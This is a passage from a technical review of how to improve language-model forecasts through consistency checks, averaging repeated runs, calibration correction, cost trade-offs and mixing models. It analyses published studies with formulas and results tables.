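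Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into a score. They imagine a market whose prices move as the trader bets, which makes the guaranteed profit smaller. If the model gives p to an event and q to its opposite, the profit is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

For 50% and 60%, this is −2 ln(0.447 + 0.548) = 0.01, or about one cent. The trader stops when the prices reach 45% and 55%. The 45% is the logit average of the model's two forecasts for the announcement, 50% and 40% (100% − 60%).

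Those two forecasts are 10 points apart, so at least one of them must be 5 or more points from the event's true probability. This check works before the outcome is known, but it doesn't reveal which forecast is wrong, and passing it proves little. A model that gives a 90% chance that the event will happen and a 10% chance that it won't passes even if the event's true probability is only 10%, and so does a model that answers 50% to every question.

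Paleka and colleagues counted a pair as inconsistent if the guaranteed profit was at least one cent. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, was inconsistent on 58% of the pairs of opposite questions from forecasting sites and 52% of those based on news articles. When the second question was a paraphrase instead, the rates were 56% and 53%.

Some of these failures must come from resampling noise, since the threshold leaves room for noise but doesn't remove it. If a model's long-run averages were perfectly consistent but its answers had a spread of 5 points, its answers to a question and its opposite would miss a total of 100% by 10 points or more about 16% of the time near 50%. Near the ends of the scale, smaller misses count as failures, so answers of 2% and 94% fail although they miss by only 4 points. The similar failure rates for opposites and paraphrases suggest that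 o1-mini's main problem was general instability between calls rather than special difficulty with the word "not".

Among the forecasters tested, those with more consistent forecasts generally had better Brier scores, but the simplest consistency checks did not reliably predict those scores. For opposite pairs, the correlation between inconsistency and Brier score was 0.60 on questions from forecasting sites and −0.36 on the news questions. For a check on conditional probabilities, the correlations were much higher, at 0.92 and 0.71. Part of the relationship arises because stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate.

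Paleka and colleagues also tried replacing GPT-4o-mini's forecasts with the consistent ones that the imaginary trader would reach. This made the forecasts more consistent but not reliably more accurate. Any gain would have been hard to detect, since averaging two forecasts that are 10 points apart improves on their average Brier score by only 0.0025.

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) ran a more demanding check on seven current models, testing whether their probability estimates were consistent with one another. For example, a model might give a 70% chance that a news source is careful, and a 90% chance that the source's claim is true if it is careful and 40% if it is careless. These imply a probability of 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 40% = 75% for the claim. If the model's direct estimate is 85%, it is inconsistent by 0.64 in log-odds. Potash asked for each estimate in a separate call, using problems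 that have exact answers.

In almost every case, newer models passed the simple checks that o1-mini often failed, although the checks used reasoning problems, not forecasts. On the harder check, two routes to the same probability gave answers that differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5.

Potash repeated some problems in three wordings, such as "What is the probability that" and "How likely is it that", to separate unstable answers from inconsistent beliefs. If the inconsistency varies between wordings with variance σ², its average over three wordings still has a noise variance of σ²/3. Subtracting this from the average squared inconsistency leaves the part that persists across wordings. Potash sent each wording only once, so σ² includes ordinary resampling noise and is an upper limit on the effect of wording. Each inconsistency also combines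 several answers, so a single answer would vary less.

| Model | Variation between wordings (log-odds) | Inconsistency that persists (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.64 | 0.35 |

When asked once, GLM and Gemini look about equally inconsistent, with typical log-odds differences of about 0.54 and 0.57. Near 50%, a log-odds difference of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. Averaging over enough wordings would reduce GLM's inconsistency to about 0.11, but Gemini's only to 0.28. Estimates of the inconsistency that remains after averaging are uncertain, and the intervals for Opus, Grok and GLM include zero.

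When a model reasoned for longer about one wording of a problem than about another, its answers were no more consistent.

In every model, larger inconsistencies went with larger errors. Direct answers that differed from the model's own decomposition by more than 0.5 had 2.2 to 4.8 times the error of those that differed by 0.1 or less. This is partly inevitable, since two numbers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. Users can still use the inconsistency to find suspect answers without knowing the right ones. Replacing the direct answer with the decomposition does not reliably reduce the error. For Gemini, the decomposition was usually closer to the truth on the inconsistent problems, but for DeepSeek and Claude Haiku, the direct answer had the smaller average error.

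## Whether averaging one model's samples improves forecasts

In November 2025, Alur and colleagues reported that averaging ten runs of their forecasting system improved its Brier score by 3.6%. They consider averaging essential, and note that it was still uncommon in research on forecasting with language models. But search and a calibration correction each seem to have improved the score more than averaging did.

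Alur and colleagues' system, AIA Forecaster, uses OpenAI's o3. The model generates its own news searches in each run, so runs differ in their evidence as well as their reasoning. Alur and colleagues attribute the differences between runs to missed facts, reliance on a wrong base rate and the occasional outlying opinion.

### Fifty forecasts for every question

Alur and colleagues collected 50 forecasts for each of 1,610 questions to see how accuracy changes with the number of runs. The questions came from 322 prediction markets on politics, economics and technology, with five forecast dates for each market. The researchers then drew random batches of up to 15 forecasts from each pool of 50 and scored the batch averages.

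The Brier score fell steeply as the number of averaged forecasts rose from one to five, and only modestly from five to fifteen. The s²/K formula predicts this pattern. Alur and colleagues adopted ten forecasts as their standard, which they describe as conservative.

### What ten runs gained

They give exact scores for a separate set of 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark whose questions come from prediction markets and data series such as share prices.

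| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run, picked at random for each question | 0.1182 |
| Mean of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Mean of ten, without the highest and lowest | 0.1142 |
| Median of ten | 0.1138 |

These scores are enough to estimate the resampling variance. According to the formula, averaging ten runs removes nine tenths of s², so

0.1182 − 0.1140 = 0.0042 = 0.9 × s²

This gives s² = 0.0047, or a typical (root-mean-square) spread of about 7 percentage points, which is within the 3 to 10 points measured for other agents that search. Subtracting s² from the single-run score gives 0.1135, the score the system would get by averaging unlimited runs. Averaging can therefore improve the score by at most about 4%, and averaging ten runs already achieves most of that improvement.

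The estimate is rough because the single-run score depends on which runs happened to be picked. A run's score on one question varies by about 2|m − o|s, where m is the long-run average answer and o is the outcome. Over 498 questions, that gives the total score a standard error of about

2 × √(0.1135 × 0.0047) / √498 = 0.002

The measured gain of 0.0042 is only about twice this. Alur and colleagues give a single-run score of 0.1199 in another experiment on the same questions, and chance could easily explain the difference between the two single-run scores. Using 0.1199 instead would make the spread 8 points and the maximum gain 5.5%.

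Scoring all ten runs and averaging the ten scores would have avoided most of this uncertainty. By Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, the gap between that average and the score of the mean forecast doesn't depend on the outcomes.

### One to five runs, on three different scores

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, an earlier version of the paper on belief states, compared one, three and five runs of an agent based on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agent answered 200 market questions from ForecastBench without seeing the market price. (The set also had 200 questions about data series, but their scores were the same for every number of runs, so the comparison may have varied only the market forecasts.)

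The main measure was a version of the log score, 100 × (1 + log₂ q), where q is the forecast probability of what happened. A forecast of 50% scores 0, and certainty in the right outcome scores 100.

| Runs averaged | Log score (higher is better) | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.6 | 16.5 points |
| 3 | 68.8 | 14.1 points |
| 5 | 70.9 | 13.0 points |

On these figures, the second and third runs added an average of 2.6 points each, and the fourth and fifth added only about 1 point each. Murphy, however, sees no sign of diminishing returns up to five runs.

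Averaging looks more valuable under the log score than under the Brier score, because the log score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Suppose two runs give 99% and 50% to an event that doesn't happen. Their log scores are −564 and 0, averaging −282, but their mean forecast of 74.5% scores −97. A system that is occasionally very wrong can therefore gain a lot from averaging a few extra runs.

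By contrast, averaging can't change the absolute error. A forecast's absolute error is the forecast itself if the event doesn't happen, and 100% minus the forecast if it does. In both cases, the error of the mean forecast equals the mean of the individual errors. Murphy makes this argument too, and reports that the absolute error stays flat as the number of runs increases. In the table, however, it falls by 3.5 points. The single run in the first row must therefore have been worse than the average of the five runs, or been processed differently. In either case, some of the improvement in the log score doesn't come from averaging.

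Murphy also analysed the sources of variation in absolute error, using five runs of each of twelve versions of the agent on all 400 questions. Differences between questions explained 62% of the variance, and differences between versions explained less than 3%. The remaining 35% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 14.5 percentage points. This is an upper limit on the typical spread between runs, because it also includes differences in how well each version suits particular questions. Averaging five runs would therefore improve the Brier score by at most 0.8 × 0.145² = 0.017.

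### Mean, median or log-odds

The choice of averaging rule made very little difference. In the ForecastBench results from Alur and colleagues, the mean, trimmed mean and median scored within 0.0004 of each other, a gap far smaller than the variation due to chance. In Murphy's comparison, the mean and median of five runs had the same overall log score.

There is less evidence on logit averaging. Alur and colleagues multiplied the log-odds of combined forecasts by √3, the extremizing factor described earlier. The result was 0.1076 when they started from the arithmetic mean and 0.1085 when they started from the logit average, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. In the later version of his paper, Murphy gives conflicting accounts of which rule does better.

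A system's treatment of failed runs can matter more than the rule. As described earlier, Murphy counts some crashed runs as 50%, and logit averaging limits the damage this does. Leaving the crashed run out avoids the damage altogether. Suppose four runs give 3% to an event that does not happen and one crashes:

| Treatment of the crash | Combined forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as 50%, arithmetic mean | 12.4% | 0.0154 |
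| Count it as 50%, logit average | 5.8% | 0.0034 |
| Leave it out | 3.0% | 0.0009 |

The damage is greatest when the other runs are nearly certain. Only about 12% of the market events in Murphy's set happened, so forecasts close to zero must have been common. A high crash rate also makes averaging look better than it is. A single crashed run scores 0.25, and averaging it with four good ones offsets most of the error without adding information about the event.

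Leaving out crashed runs is harder to justify if runs tend to crash after taking a particular line of research, because the remaining runs would then be a biased selection. Rerunning the crashed runs has the same drawback. Either approach should work for crashes caused by a timeout or a network error.

### Asking a model to reconcile the runs

Averaging ignores the reasons behind the forecasts. A model that read all ten explanations might notice that one run had found a decisive fact and the others had missed it. Alur and colleagues tried three versions of this idea on the same 498 questions:

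| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| A model picks the best of the ten forecasts | 0.1191 |
| A model reads the ten forecasts and writes its own | 0.1168 |
| Plain mean of the ten | 0.1140 |
| A model searches again to settle the disagreements | 0.1125 |

The first method was hardly better than a random pick, which scored 0.1199 in this experiment. The second, which Halawi and colleagues proposed in 2024, was also worse than the plain mean. Alur and colleagues read the model's reasoning and found that the model gave too much weight to outlying opinions.

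In the version that searched again, the model first lists what the ten runs disagree about, such as how often similar events have happened. It then searches for evidence on those points, gives a new forecast, and rates its confidence that the forecast has moved in the right direction. The system uses the new forecast only if that confidence is high, and otherwise keeps the mean.

Its score of 0.1125 is lower than the 0.1135 that averaging unlimited runs would reach, so if the improvement is real, some of it must come from reducing the error that all the runs share. The final forecast was also more accurate than every one of the ten runs on 3.8% of the questions. An average can't achieve this, because the outcome is either 0 or 1 and an average lies between the highest and lowest forecasts. On those questions the model must have gone beyond the range of the ten runs, presumably because of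 something it found.

The improvement over the mean is still small. A difference of 0.0015 over 498 questions adds up to 0.75, about the same as changing one forecast from 13% to 100% for an event that happened. The researchers tested the system on past events, so searching again also gives it another chance to find the outcome. They estimate that about 1.65% of search results revealed information from after the forecast date. This barely affected the score in their checks, but they ran those checks without the reconciling step.

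Murphy briefly tried a similar method with five runs and found it worse than the plain mean on ForecastBench, though he gives no figures. He gave the reconciling model the runs' reasoning but not their probabilities. His version may also have lacked the rule that keeps the mean unless the reconciling model is confident. That could explain the different result, because a model that overreacts to outliers does less harm if it only occasionally replaces the mean.

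In *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a larger advantage for a final model that can search. They used GPT-5.4 agents that chose answers instead of stating probabilities, and they filtered out web content from after the forecast date. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| Method | 80 Polymarket questions | 61 questions from FutureX | Rounds of tool calls per Polymarket question |
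|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 58.6 | 33.1 | not given |
| Majority vote of three | 61.0 | 36.0 | 51 |
| Majority vote of five | 62.3 | 36.8 | 81 |
| Planned research and a final model | 65.0 | 39.5 | 47 |

In the last row, a planning model gives two to four agents different angles to research, such as historical patterns or recent news. A final model compares their reports, searches again if necessary and writes the answer. This method beat the vote of five with 42% fewer rounds of tool calls. It differs from the votes both in how the agents work and in how the system combines their answers, so the final model may account for only part of the improvement.

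Voting helped mainly on questions with a short list of possible answers. On the easiest FutureX questions, the score rose from 70 with one agent to 88 with five agents voting. On the open-ended ones, it rose only from 22.5 to 23.9, probably because agents rarely give the same number. The samples are small. Going from three votes to five on Polymarket raised the score by 1.3 points, about one more correct answer out of 80, and Chai and colleagues ran each vote only once.

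### Whether disagreement between runs signals error

If runs disagree most on the questions a model gets wrong, the spread would be a useful warning even where averaging does little for accuracy. *When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) found a link between disagreement and error on questions with definite answers. Four models from OpenAI and Anthropic each answered 130 prompts five times: 50 school arithmetic problems, 50 multiple-choice questions and 30 instructions with a strict format, such as listing three colors in a particular data format.

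They measured disagreement by entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of the five samples that gave a particular answer. If all five agree, the entropy is 0. If one dissents, it is

−0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 = 0.50

Most correct majority answers had an entropy of 0, while the entropies of the wrong ones centered on about 0.5. The AUC, here the chance that a wrong answer has higher entropy than a correct one (with ties counting half), ranged from 0.64 to 0.80 across models. GPT-4o had the lowest AUC, and its uncertainty interval extended almost down to 0.5, the value expected if entropy did not help distinguish wrong answers from correct ones.

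The AUC was 0.68 for arithmetic, 0.66 for multiple choice and 0.96 for format instructions. The last figure is not comparable with the other two because, for the format prompts, Arana and colleagues recorded each "answer" as whether the output met the instruction, which is also their test of correctness. The entropy therefore measured how often the model succeeded, and a user would need a way to check the outputs before calculating it.

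Disagreement between samples means something different when the answers are probabilities. A steady forecast can have a large error, as earlier examples showed, while a model that gives an event that almost never happens 3% on one run and 9% on the next will score very well. The average forecast already indicates how large an error to expect, because a calibrated forecast of p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p). Zhu and Griffiths found that repeated answers vary most near 50%, which is also where p(1 − p) is largest. So larger spread would accompany larger errors even if it added no information beyond the average.

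A fair test would ask whether forecasts with a large spread have larger errors than their averages imply. For an average forecast p̄, the excess is

(p̄ − o)² − p̄(1 − p̄) = (o − p̄)(1 − 2p̄)

For forecasts that average 20%, the excess is 0.6 × (o − 0.2), which is positive on average only if more than 20% of the events happen. In general, a positive excess means that the forecasts are overconfident, or too far from 50%. If disputed forecasts are overconfident, moving them toward 50% should improve them.

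Murphy tried exactly this. His rule takes the average log-odds of the five runs and multiplies it by a factor α, which depends on the standard deviation of their log-odds, σ:

α = 1 − 0.7σ, but never less than 0.3

The idea comes from a statistical model in which the runs are noisy readings of one underlying value, and a forecaster should trust them less when the noise is large. For K runs, the model gives α = Kτ²/(Kτ² + σ²), where τ is how much the underlying log-odds typically vary between questions. Murphy's rule is a rough substitute that avoids estimating τ, but it moves forecasts much further. The table shows how the formula and Murphy's rule each change a forecast from five runs whose average log-odds correspond to 80%, assuming τ = 2.

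| Standard deviation of the runs' log-odds | Statistical model | Murphy's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 71% |
| 1.0 | 79% | 60% |

A standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds is about 8 percentage points near 80%, so the rule makes a large adjustment for ordinary disagreement. The rule is even more extreme near 0% and 100%, where small differences in probability are large differences in log-odds. For example, runs of 1%, 1%, 1%, 3% and 3% agree for most practical purposes, but the rule would turn them into a forecast of 7% or more.

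On the ForecastBench market questions, the rule lowered the log score from 70.9 to 63.3, slightly below the score for a single run. When Murphy later tuned the amount of shrinkage on ForecastBench, the best amount was zero. On 113 questions from a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, the rule improved the Brier score slightly, from 0.146 to 0.143. But he had chosen the rule's constants using those same questions, and the uncertainty intervals are many times wider than the difference.

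These results are stronger evidence against this way of using the spread than against using the spread at all. A rule based on percentage points, or one that adjusted only forecasts between 20% and 80%, might do better. So far there is good evidence that disagreement between samples helps identify wrong answers on quiz-like tasks, but little evidence that it adds information about a forecast beyond what the average provides. Disagreement is still useful for finding questions where a person should read the explanations, as in the WorldAtlas case.

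### Calibration is a separate improvement

Forecasting systems often correct the average, so published scores include the gains from both averaging and correction. Alur and colleagues used a form of Platt scaling that multiplies the log-odds of the final forecast by a constant. With a constant of √3, their Brier score improved from 0.1140 to 0.1076. That improvement of 0.0064 is about 1.5 times the improvement from averaging ten runs.

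Some of the improvement may come from the model that searches again. Alur and colleagues describe 0.1076 both as the score of the corrected mean and as the score of the complete system, which includes that model. If the second description is right, the correction accounts for the 0.0049 drop from 0.1125 to 0.1076. If the first is right, the corrected mean and the complete system have the same score, and there is no sign that searching again helps once the forecasts are calibrated.

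Averaging accounts for only a small part of this correction. By the calculation in the theory section, with a spread of 7 points instead of 10, averaging ten runs makes forecasts underconfident by only about 5%. The rest corrects for hedging that every run shares, so a user could apply it to a single run. Alur and colleagues do not report a score for corrected single runs, but most of the improvement would probably remain.

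The best constant also depends on the questions. Fitting it to the ForecastBench questions, leaving out each question in turn, gave a score of 0.1071. Fitting it to an older set of questions and applying it to ForecastBench gave a worse score, 0.1104, which was also worse than the score with the fixed √3.

Murphy found that a single correction could fail when questions came from very different sources. One group of ForecastBench questions asks whether vaccines will exist by a certain date, and the answer is almost always No. Forecasts for these questions should be close to zero, but a correction fitted to all the questions can pull them toward the middle. He therefore added a separate adjustment for each source. For a version of the model that had no search and started from each source's usual rate, the single correction made no significant difference, while the correction with separate adjustments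 clearly improved the forecasts. On the 113 Metaculus questions, which all had the same source, an ordinary correction improved the Brier score of the five-run average from 0.146 to 0.136.

### How many runs are worth paying for

Murphy puts the cost of five runs on each of 400 questions at about $230, or roughly 12 cents per run. A run takes between one and eight minutes, but runs can happen in parallel, so extra runs add little delay. The table combines this price with the spread implied by the scores from Alur and colleagues. The two systems use different models, so the table is only a rough guide to scale.

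| Runs per question | Expected Brier score | Share of the possible gain | Cost for 400 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1182 | 0% | $46 |
| 2 | 0.1159 | 50% | $92 |
| 3 | 0.1151 | 67% | $138 |
| 5 | 0.1145 | 80% | $230 |
| 10 | 0.1140 | 90% | $460 |
| 50 | 0.1136 | 98% | $2,300 |

Adding a second run improves the forecast more than adding the next 48 combined. Search is a better first addition than more runs. The system from Alur and colleagues scored 0.1140 with search and 0.1230 without it (lower is better). Calibration needs no additional model calls, but it requires either some resolved questions or trust in a standard constant.

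Whether the sixth or the tenth run is worthwhile depends on what is at stake. Imagine that someone offers a contract that pays $1 if the event happens, at a price equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $1. The user buys it if the price is below the forecast p and sells it if the price is above. If the event happens, the average profit is

p(1 − p/2) − (1 − p)²/2 = 0.5 − (1 − p)²

The last term is the Brier score, and the same holds if the event does not happen. In this setting, an improvement of 0.0042 is worth 0.42 cents per $1 contract. Nine more runs cost about $1.04, so they pay for themselves only on a contract of about $250 or more. The gain is smaller in real markets, because their prices are usually already close to a good forecast.

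The best number of runs follows from the same reasoning. If the contract is for V dollars and each run costs c, then the expected loss from noise plus the cost of the runs is Vs²/K + cK. This is smallest when

K = s × √(V/c)

If the spread between runs is 7 points and each run costs 12 cents, the number of runs worth taking is about two for a $100 contract, six for $1,000 and twenty for $10,000. Doubling the spread doubles that number, while doubling the stakes raises it by about 40%.

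The spread differs greatly between questions, so giving every question the same number of runs wastes some of them. For a fixed total, the remaining noise is smallest when each question gets runs in proportion to its spread. Suppose 80 questions have a spread of 2 percentage points, 20 have a spread of 15, and 500 runs are available. Five runs per question would leave an average noise variance of 0.00096. Using about two runs for each low-spread question and sixteen for each high-spread one would reduce this to 0.00042.

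A user can't know in advance how much a model's estimates will vary on a question, but can start with two or three runs and add more if they disagree. Arana and colleagues tested a similar approach on quiz-like tasks. Asking a model to try again with step-by-step reasoning only when its samples disagreed was about as accurate as doing so every time, and used fewer tokens. However, two or three runs can easily agree by chance even when the model's estimates vary widely.

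## More samples of one model, or different models and prompts

A user who can afford several calls per question can split them among different models. Models from different companies may make different mistakes, in which case averaging their estimates can remove error that resampling one model would leave. But a call to a less accurate model uses money that could have paid for another call to the best one.

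In an early success for mixing models, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) took the median forecast of 12 models on 31 yes-or-no questions from a live tournament. The median's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of a crowd of 925 people, according to *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026). With only 31 questions, the test could have missed a fairly large difference. It also did not establish whether the 12 models together were better than the best of them alone.

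### Dividing five calls among five models

Aitchison and colleagues asked how best to divide a fixed number of forecasts among models. They used 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament for AI systems. Five models each forecast every question three times from the same evidence. The models were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b with extra training on forecasting. The researchers scored all 101 possible teams of five forecasts that included at most three from any one model.

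The best team consisted of two calls to the specially trained model and one each to Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. To find out how much each member mattered, the researchers looked for the best team that excluded it. Scores are on the log scale described earlier, where a perfect forecast earns 100 points.

| Model left out | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 1.7 |
| Specially trained gpt-oss-120b | 0.6 |
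| GPT-5 | less than 0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | less than 0.1 |

Grok ranked only third when each model forecast alone, but its forecasts were less like those of the other leading models. GPT-5's and Gemini's forecasts were similar enough that removing either model hardly hurt the ensemble's performance. In a related test, combining just those two gained at most about 0.6 points over the better of them, while adding the specially trained model gained about 2.7.

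These differences are small given that there were only 113 questions. Grok's contribution of 1.7 points per question comes to about 190 points in total. Aitchison and colleagues kept every combined forecast between 5% and 95%, so moving a single forecast from the wrong limit to the right one would gain 425 points, more than twice Grok's whole contribution. They give no confidence intervals and regard the order of the models as more reliable than the sizes of the losses, but even the order could easily change on another tournament's questions. They also chose the best team using the same questions they scored it on, which inflates its score.

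The experiment is also a weak test of resampling. The cap of three excludes every team with four or five calls to one model, so the best team had to be a mixture. The scoring formula also used each model's average over all three of its samples, however many calls the team gave it, so a second call to a model increased its weight without reducing its noise. The experiment therefore shows which models should get weight on these questions, but not how much resampling helps by reducing noise.

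### Four runs of three models

Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*. They work at FutureSearch, a company that offers forecasts through an app. Their agents searched only web pages saved when the questions were written, so the agents couldn't find the outcomes. The table gives results for 1,367 questions. The cost of the mean is the total cost of its four runs.

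| Forecast | Brier score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, first run | 0.130 | $0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, second run | 0.130 | $0.55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.141 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.152 | $0.24 |
| Mean of the four runs | 0.125 | $1.64 |
| FutureSearch's own system | 0.119 | $1.68 |

The mean scored 0.005 better than the best single run, although two of the four forecasts it averaged were clearly worse than Opus. The four scores average 0.138, so by Krogh and Vedelsby's identity the forecasts typically differed from their mean by about 11 or 12 percentage points.

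The comparison doesn't show whether the improvement came from using different models or from using more runs, because it has no score for the mean of two or four Opus runs. In a separate test on 200 questions selected for their difficulty, eight Opus runs had a mean spread of 8 points. If the spread were 8 points on every question, averaging four Opus runs would lower the score by ¾ × 0.08² = 0.0048, also to about 0.125. With a spread of 4 points, four Opus runs would score about 0.129. Another model's runs had disagreed on some of the difficult questions, so the usual spread is probably below 8 points, and mixing models probably accounts for some of the improvement.

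Cost also favors mixing models here. A second Opus run costs 55 cents, while one run each of Gemini and GPT-5.4 costs 54 cents in total. The published comparison doesn't show which option improves a first Opus run more, because it gives a score only for all four runs combined.

On 45% of the difficult questions, all eight Opus runs were on the wrong side of 50%, so averaging them could not move the forecast to the right side. Some of these may have been good forecasts where the less likely outcome happened. Others reflected a failure the runs shared.

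FutureSearch's *Run agents twice for fun and profit* recommends repeated runs based on these results, and gives an example. In October 2025, an agent forecast whether Brazil's lower house would pass a long-stalled environmental bill by the end of the year. In the first run, the agent made 17 searches about bill numbers and procedure and estimated 30%. In the second, it happened to search more broadly and found that Brazil was about to host the COP30 climate summit, which gave politicians a reason to act. It estimated 35%. The bill passed two weeks later.

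Averaging those two forecasts gives a Brier score only 0.0006 better than the average of their separate scores, because the run that found the crucial fact barely changed its forecast. Someone who read both explanations and gave the summit more weight could have improved the score far more. FutureSearch also has a commercial interest in the advice, since its app often uses several agents.

FutureSearch's own system beat the mean of four runs at almost the same cost. It combines repeated runs with other techniques, such as showing agents the forecasts for related questions and correcting calibration. The company keeps private how its current production system works, so outsiders can't tell how much averaging contributes.

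A better prompt can help more than extra calls. When Liptay and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a fixed summary of the evidence, adding forecasting advice to a short prompt improved its score from 0.141 to 0.129. That is more than twice the improvement of the four-run mean over Opus. The advice made no difference to Opus when it did its own research, where it scored 0.131 with either prompt.

### How different the models' errors are

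Some algebra shows when a weaker model is worth adding. Let A be the Brier score of the better model, B that of the weaker one, and ρ the correlation between their errors across questions. If neither model leans toward Yes or No overall, the average of one forecast from each scores

(A + B + 2ρ√(AB)) / 4

The mixture therefore helps if the weaker model isn't too much worse. The table shows how much worse it can be, assuming a correlation of 0.97 between two calls to the same model, as in an earlier example.

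| Correlation between the models' errors | Mixture beats one call to the better model if the weaker model's score is worse by less than | Mixture beats two calls to the better model if it is worse by less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70% | 65% |
| 0.77 | 27% | 23% |
| 0.9 | 11% | 7% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 2% |

The figure of 0.77 comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), which compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. The models had probably seen some of the outcomes in training, but the average correlation was almost the same, 0.78, without the questions Spiro flagged for this reason. Spiro describes the three models as "a single oracle with noise" and concludes that consulting all of them is only marginally more informative than consulting one.

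The correlation doesn't justify such a strong conclusion, because both errors are calculated from the same outcome. If two forecasters pick random numbers between 0% and 100% for events that happen half the time, the outcome contributes a variance of 0.25 to both errors, and each random forecast adds 0.083. The correlation between their errors is 0.25/0.333 = 0.75, even though their forecasts are unrelated. The correlation still belongs in the formula above, which uses errors as the Brier score counts them, but it can't show that models arrive at their estimates in similar ways.

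Spiro's other figures suggest that averaging the three models would have helped. Their Brier scores were 0.161 for Claude, 0.182 for Gemini and 0.183 for GPT-4o. Together with the three correlations and each model's average bias, these scores imply that a plain mean would have scored about 0.150, 7% better than Claude alone. The mean would still have been too high, because all three models overestimated the probability of Yes, by 7 to 14 points on average. That shared bias would have accounted for about 0.012 of the mean's score. Adding a fourth model with the same bias would not remove it, though a calibration correction could.

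These are old models, but Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) provide a broader test in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, using forecasts from 70 models on ForecastBench. They sorted the models into 16 overlapping groups that had answered the same questions, left out the best model in each group, and paired up the others. The plain mean of the two forecasts beat both models in 736 of the 1,121 pairs (66%), and in the rest the better model did at least as well alone.

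### When one model beats the mixture

The benefit of mixing models looks smaller when the comparison is with the best model available. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) had models assess 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Each model compared every pair of projects in both orders, 870 comparisons in total, to rank the projects by how much money it expected them to raise.

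Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual one. Combining the top three models, or all 20, gave a worse ranking than Gemini's alone. The main exception was combining Gemini with GPT-5 Mini, whose own ranking had a correlation of 0.71. Together they reached 0.77, but chance could explain the improvement.

If two rankings have correlations r₁ and r₂ with the outcome and c with each other, averaging them gives a correlation of roughly

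(r₁ + r₂) / √(2(1 + c))

The best human judge scored 0.45, and adding that person's ranking to Gemini's lowered the result to 0.67. By this formula, the two rankings had a correlation of about 0.58. The correlation would have had to be below 0.29 for the person to improve on Gemini's score. A much weaker judge can help, but only if its ranking has a low correlation with the stronger judge's.

Fortuna and Bertalanič found a similar limit when models estimated quantities. Mixing five models of similar accuracy gave an error 6.6% lower than the average error from using five answers from just one of them. But the mixture was no better than five answers from the best of those models. None of the 4,928 possible mixtures of two to five of their 15 models significantly beat five answers from the most accurate of the 15.

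The error of Fortuna and Bertalanič's five-model mixtures depended almost entirely on how accurate the members were (a correlation of 0.98), and hardly at all on how strongly the members' errors correlated. Their experiment used a very different set of models from Aitchison and colleagues', which may explain the apparent conflict with the finding about Grok. Aitchison and colleagues' five models scored within a few points of each other, so diversity was the main difference between them. Fortuna and Bertalanič's models got within the right order of magnitude anywhere from 12% to 34% of the time, depending on the model, and diversity didn't make up for such differences in accuracy.

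Varying the prompts helped less. When Fortuna and Bertalanič gave each of five models its own template for breaking a problem into steps, the error fell by 4.6%, but the improvement was not significant after they corrected for the number of prompt changes they tested. Discussion between copies of the same model also helped little. After two rounds of reading each other's answers, teams of five disagreed 93% less, but their error was only 2.1% below that of a single answer, and each team had to generate fifteen answers. Models that revised their answers without seeing any others improved by about as much.

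A user doesn't know in advance which model will be best. Csaszar and colleagues repeated their tournament with 26 other projects, and the models' performance in the two tournaments had a correlation of only 0.54. Gemini's advantage over the mixtures therefore comes partly from singling it out after the results were known. Someone who picks one model based on 30 past questions may pick the wrong one, and a mixture of good models limits how much accuracy they could lose that way.

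### Learned weights

A user can estimate how much weight to give each model if enough questions have resolved. Peng and colleagues fitted the weights on half of each group's questions and tested them on the other half. They then asked whether two weaker models could match the best one in their group.

| | Learned weights | Plain mean |
|---|---|---|
| Groups where at least one weaker pair matched or beat the best model | 11 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
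| Share of all pairs that matched or beat the best model | 28% | 6% |
| Share of all pairs that matched or beat both of their own members | 96% | 66% |

The first row overstates what a user could expect, because each group had about 70 pairs on average and the row counts the best one, which nobody could have identified without the test results. The second row is closer to what a user would get from an arbitrary pair. Adding more models brought little further improvement. A combination of three weaker models matched the best model in 12 groups, and a combination of four or five did so in 11.

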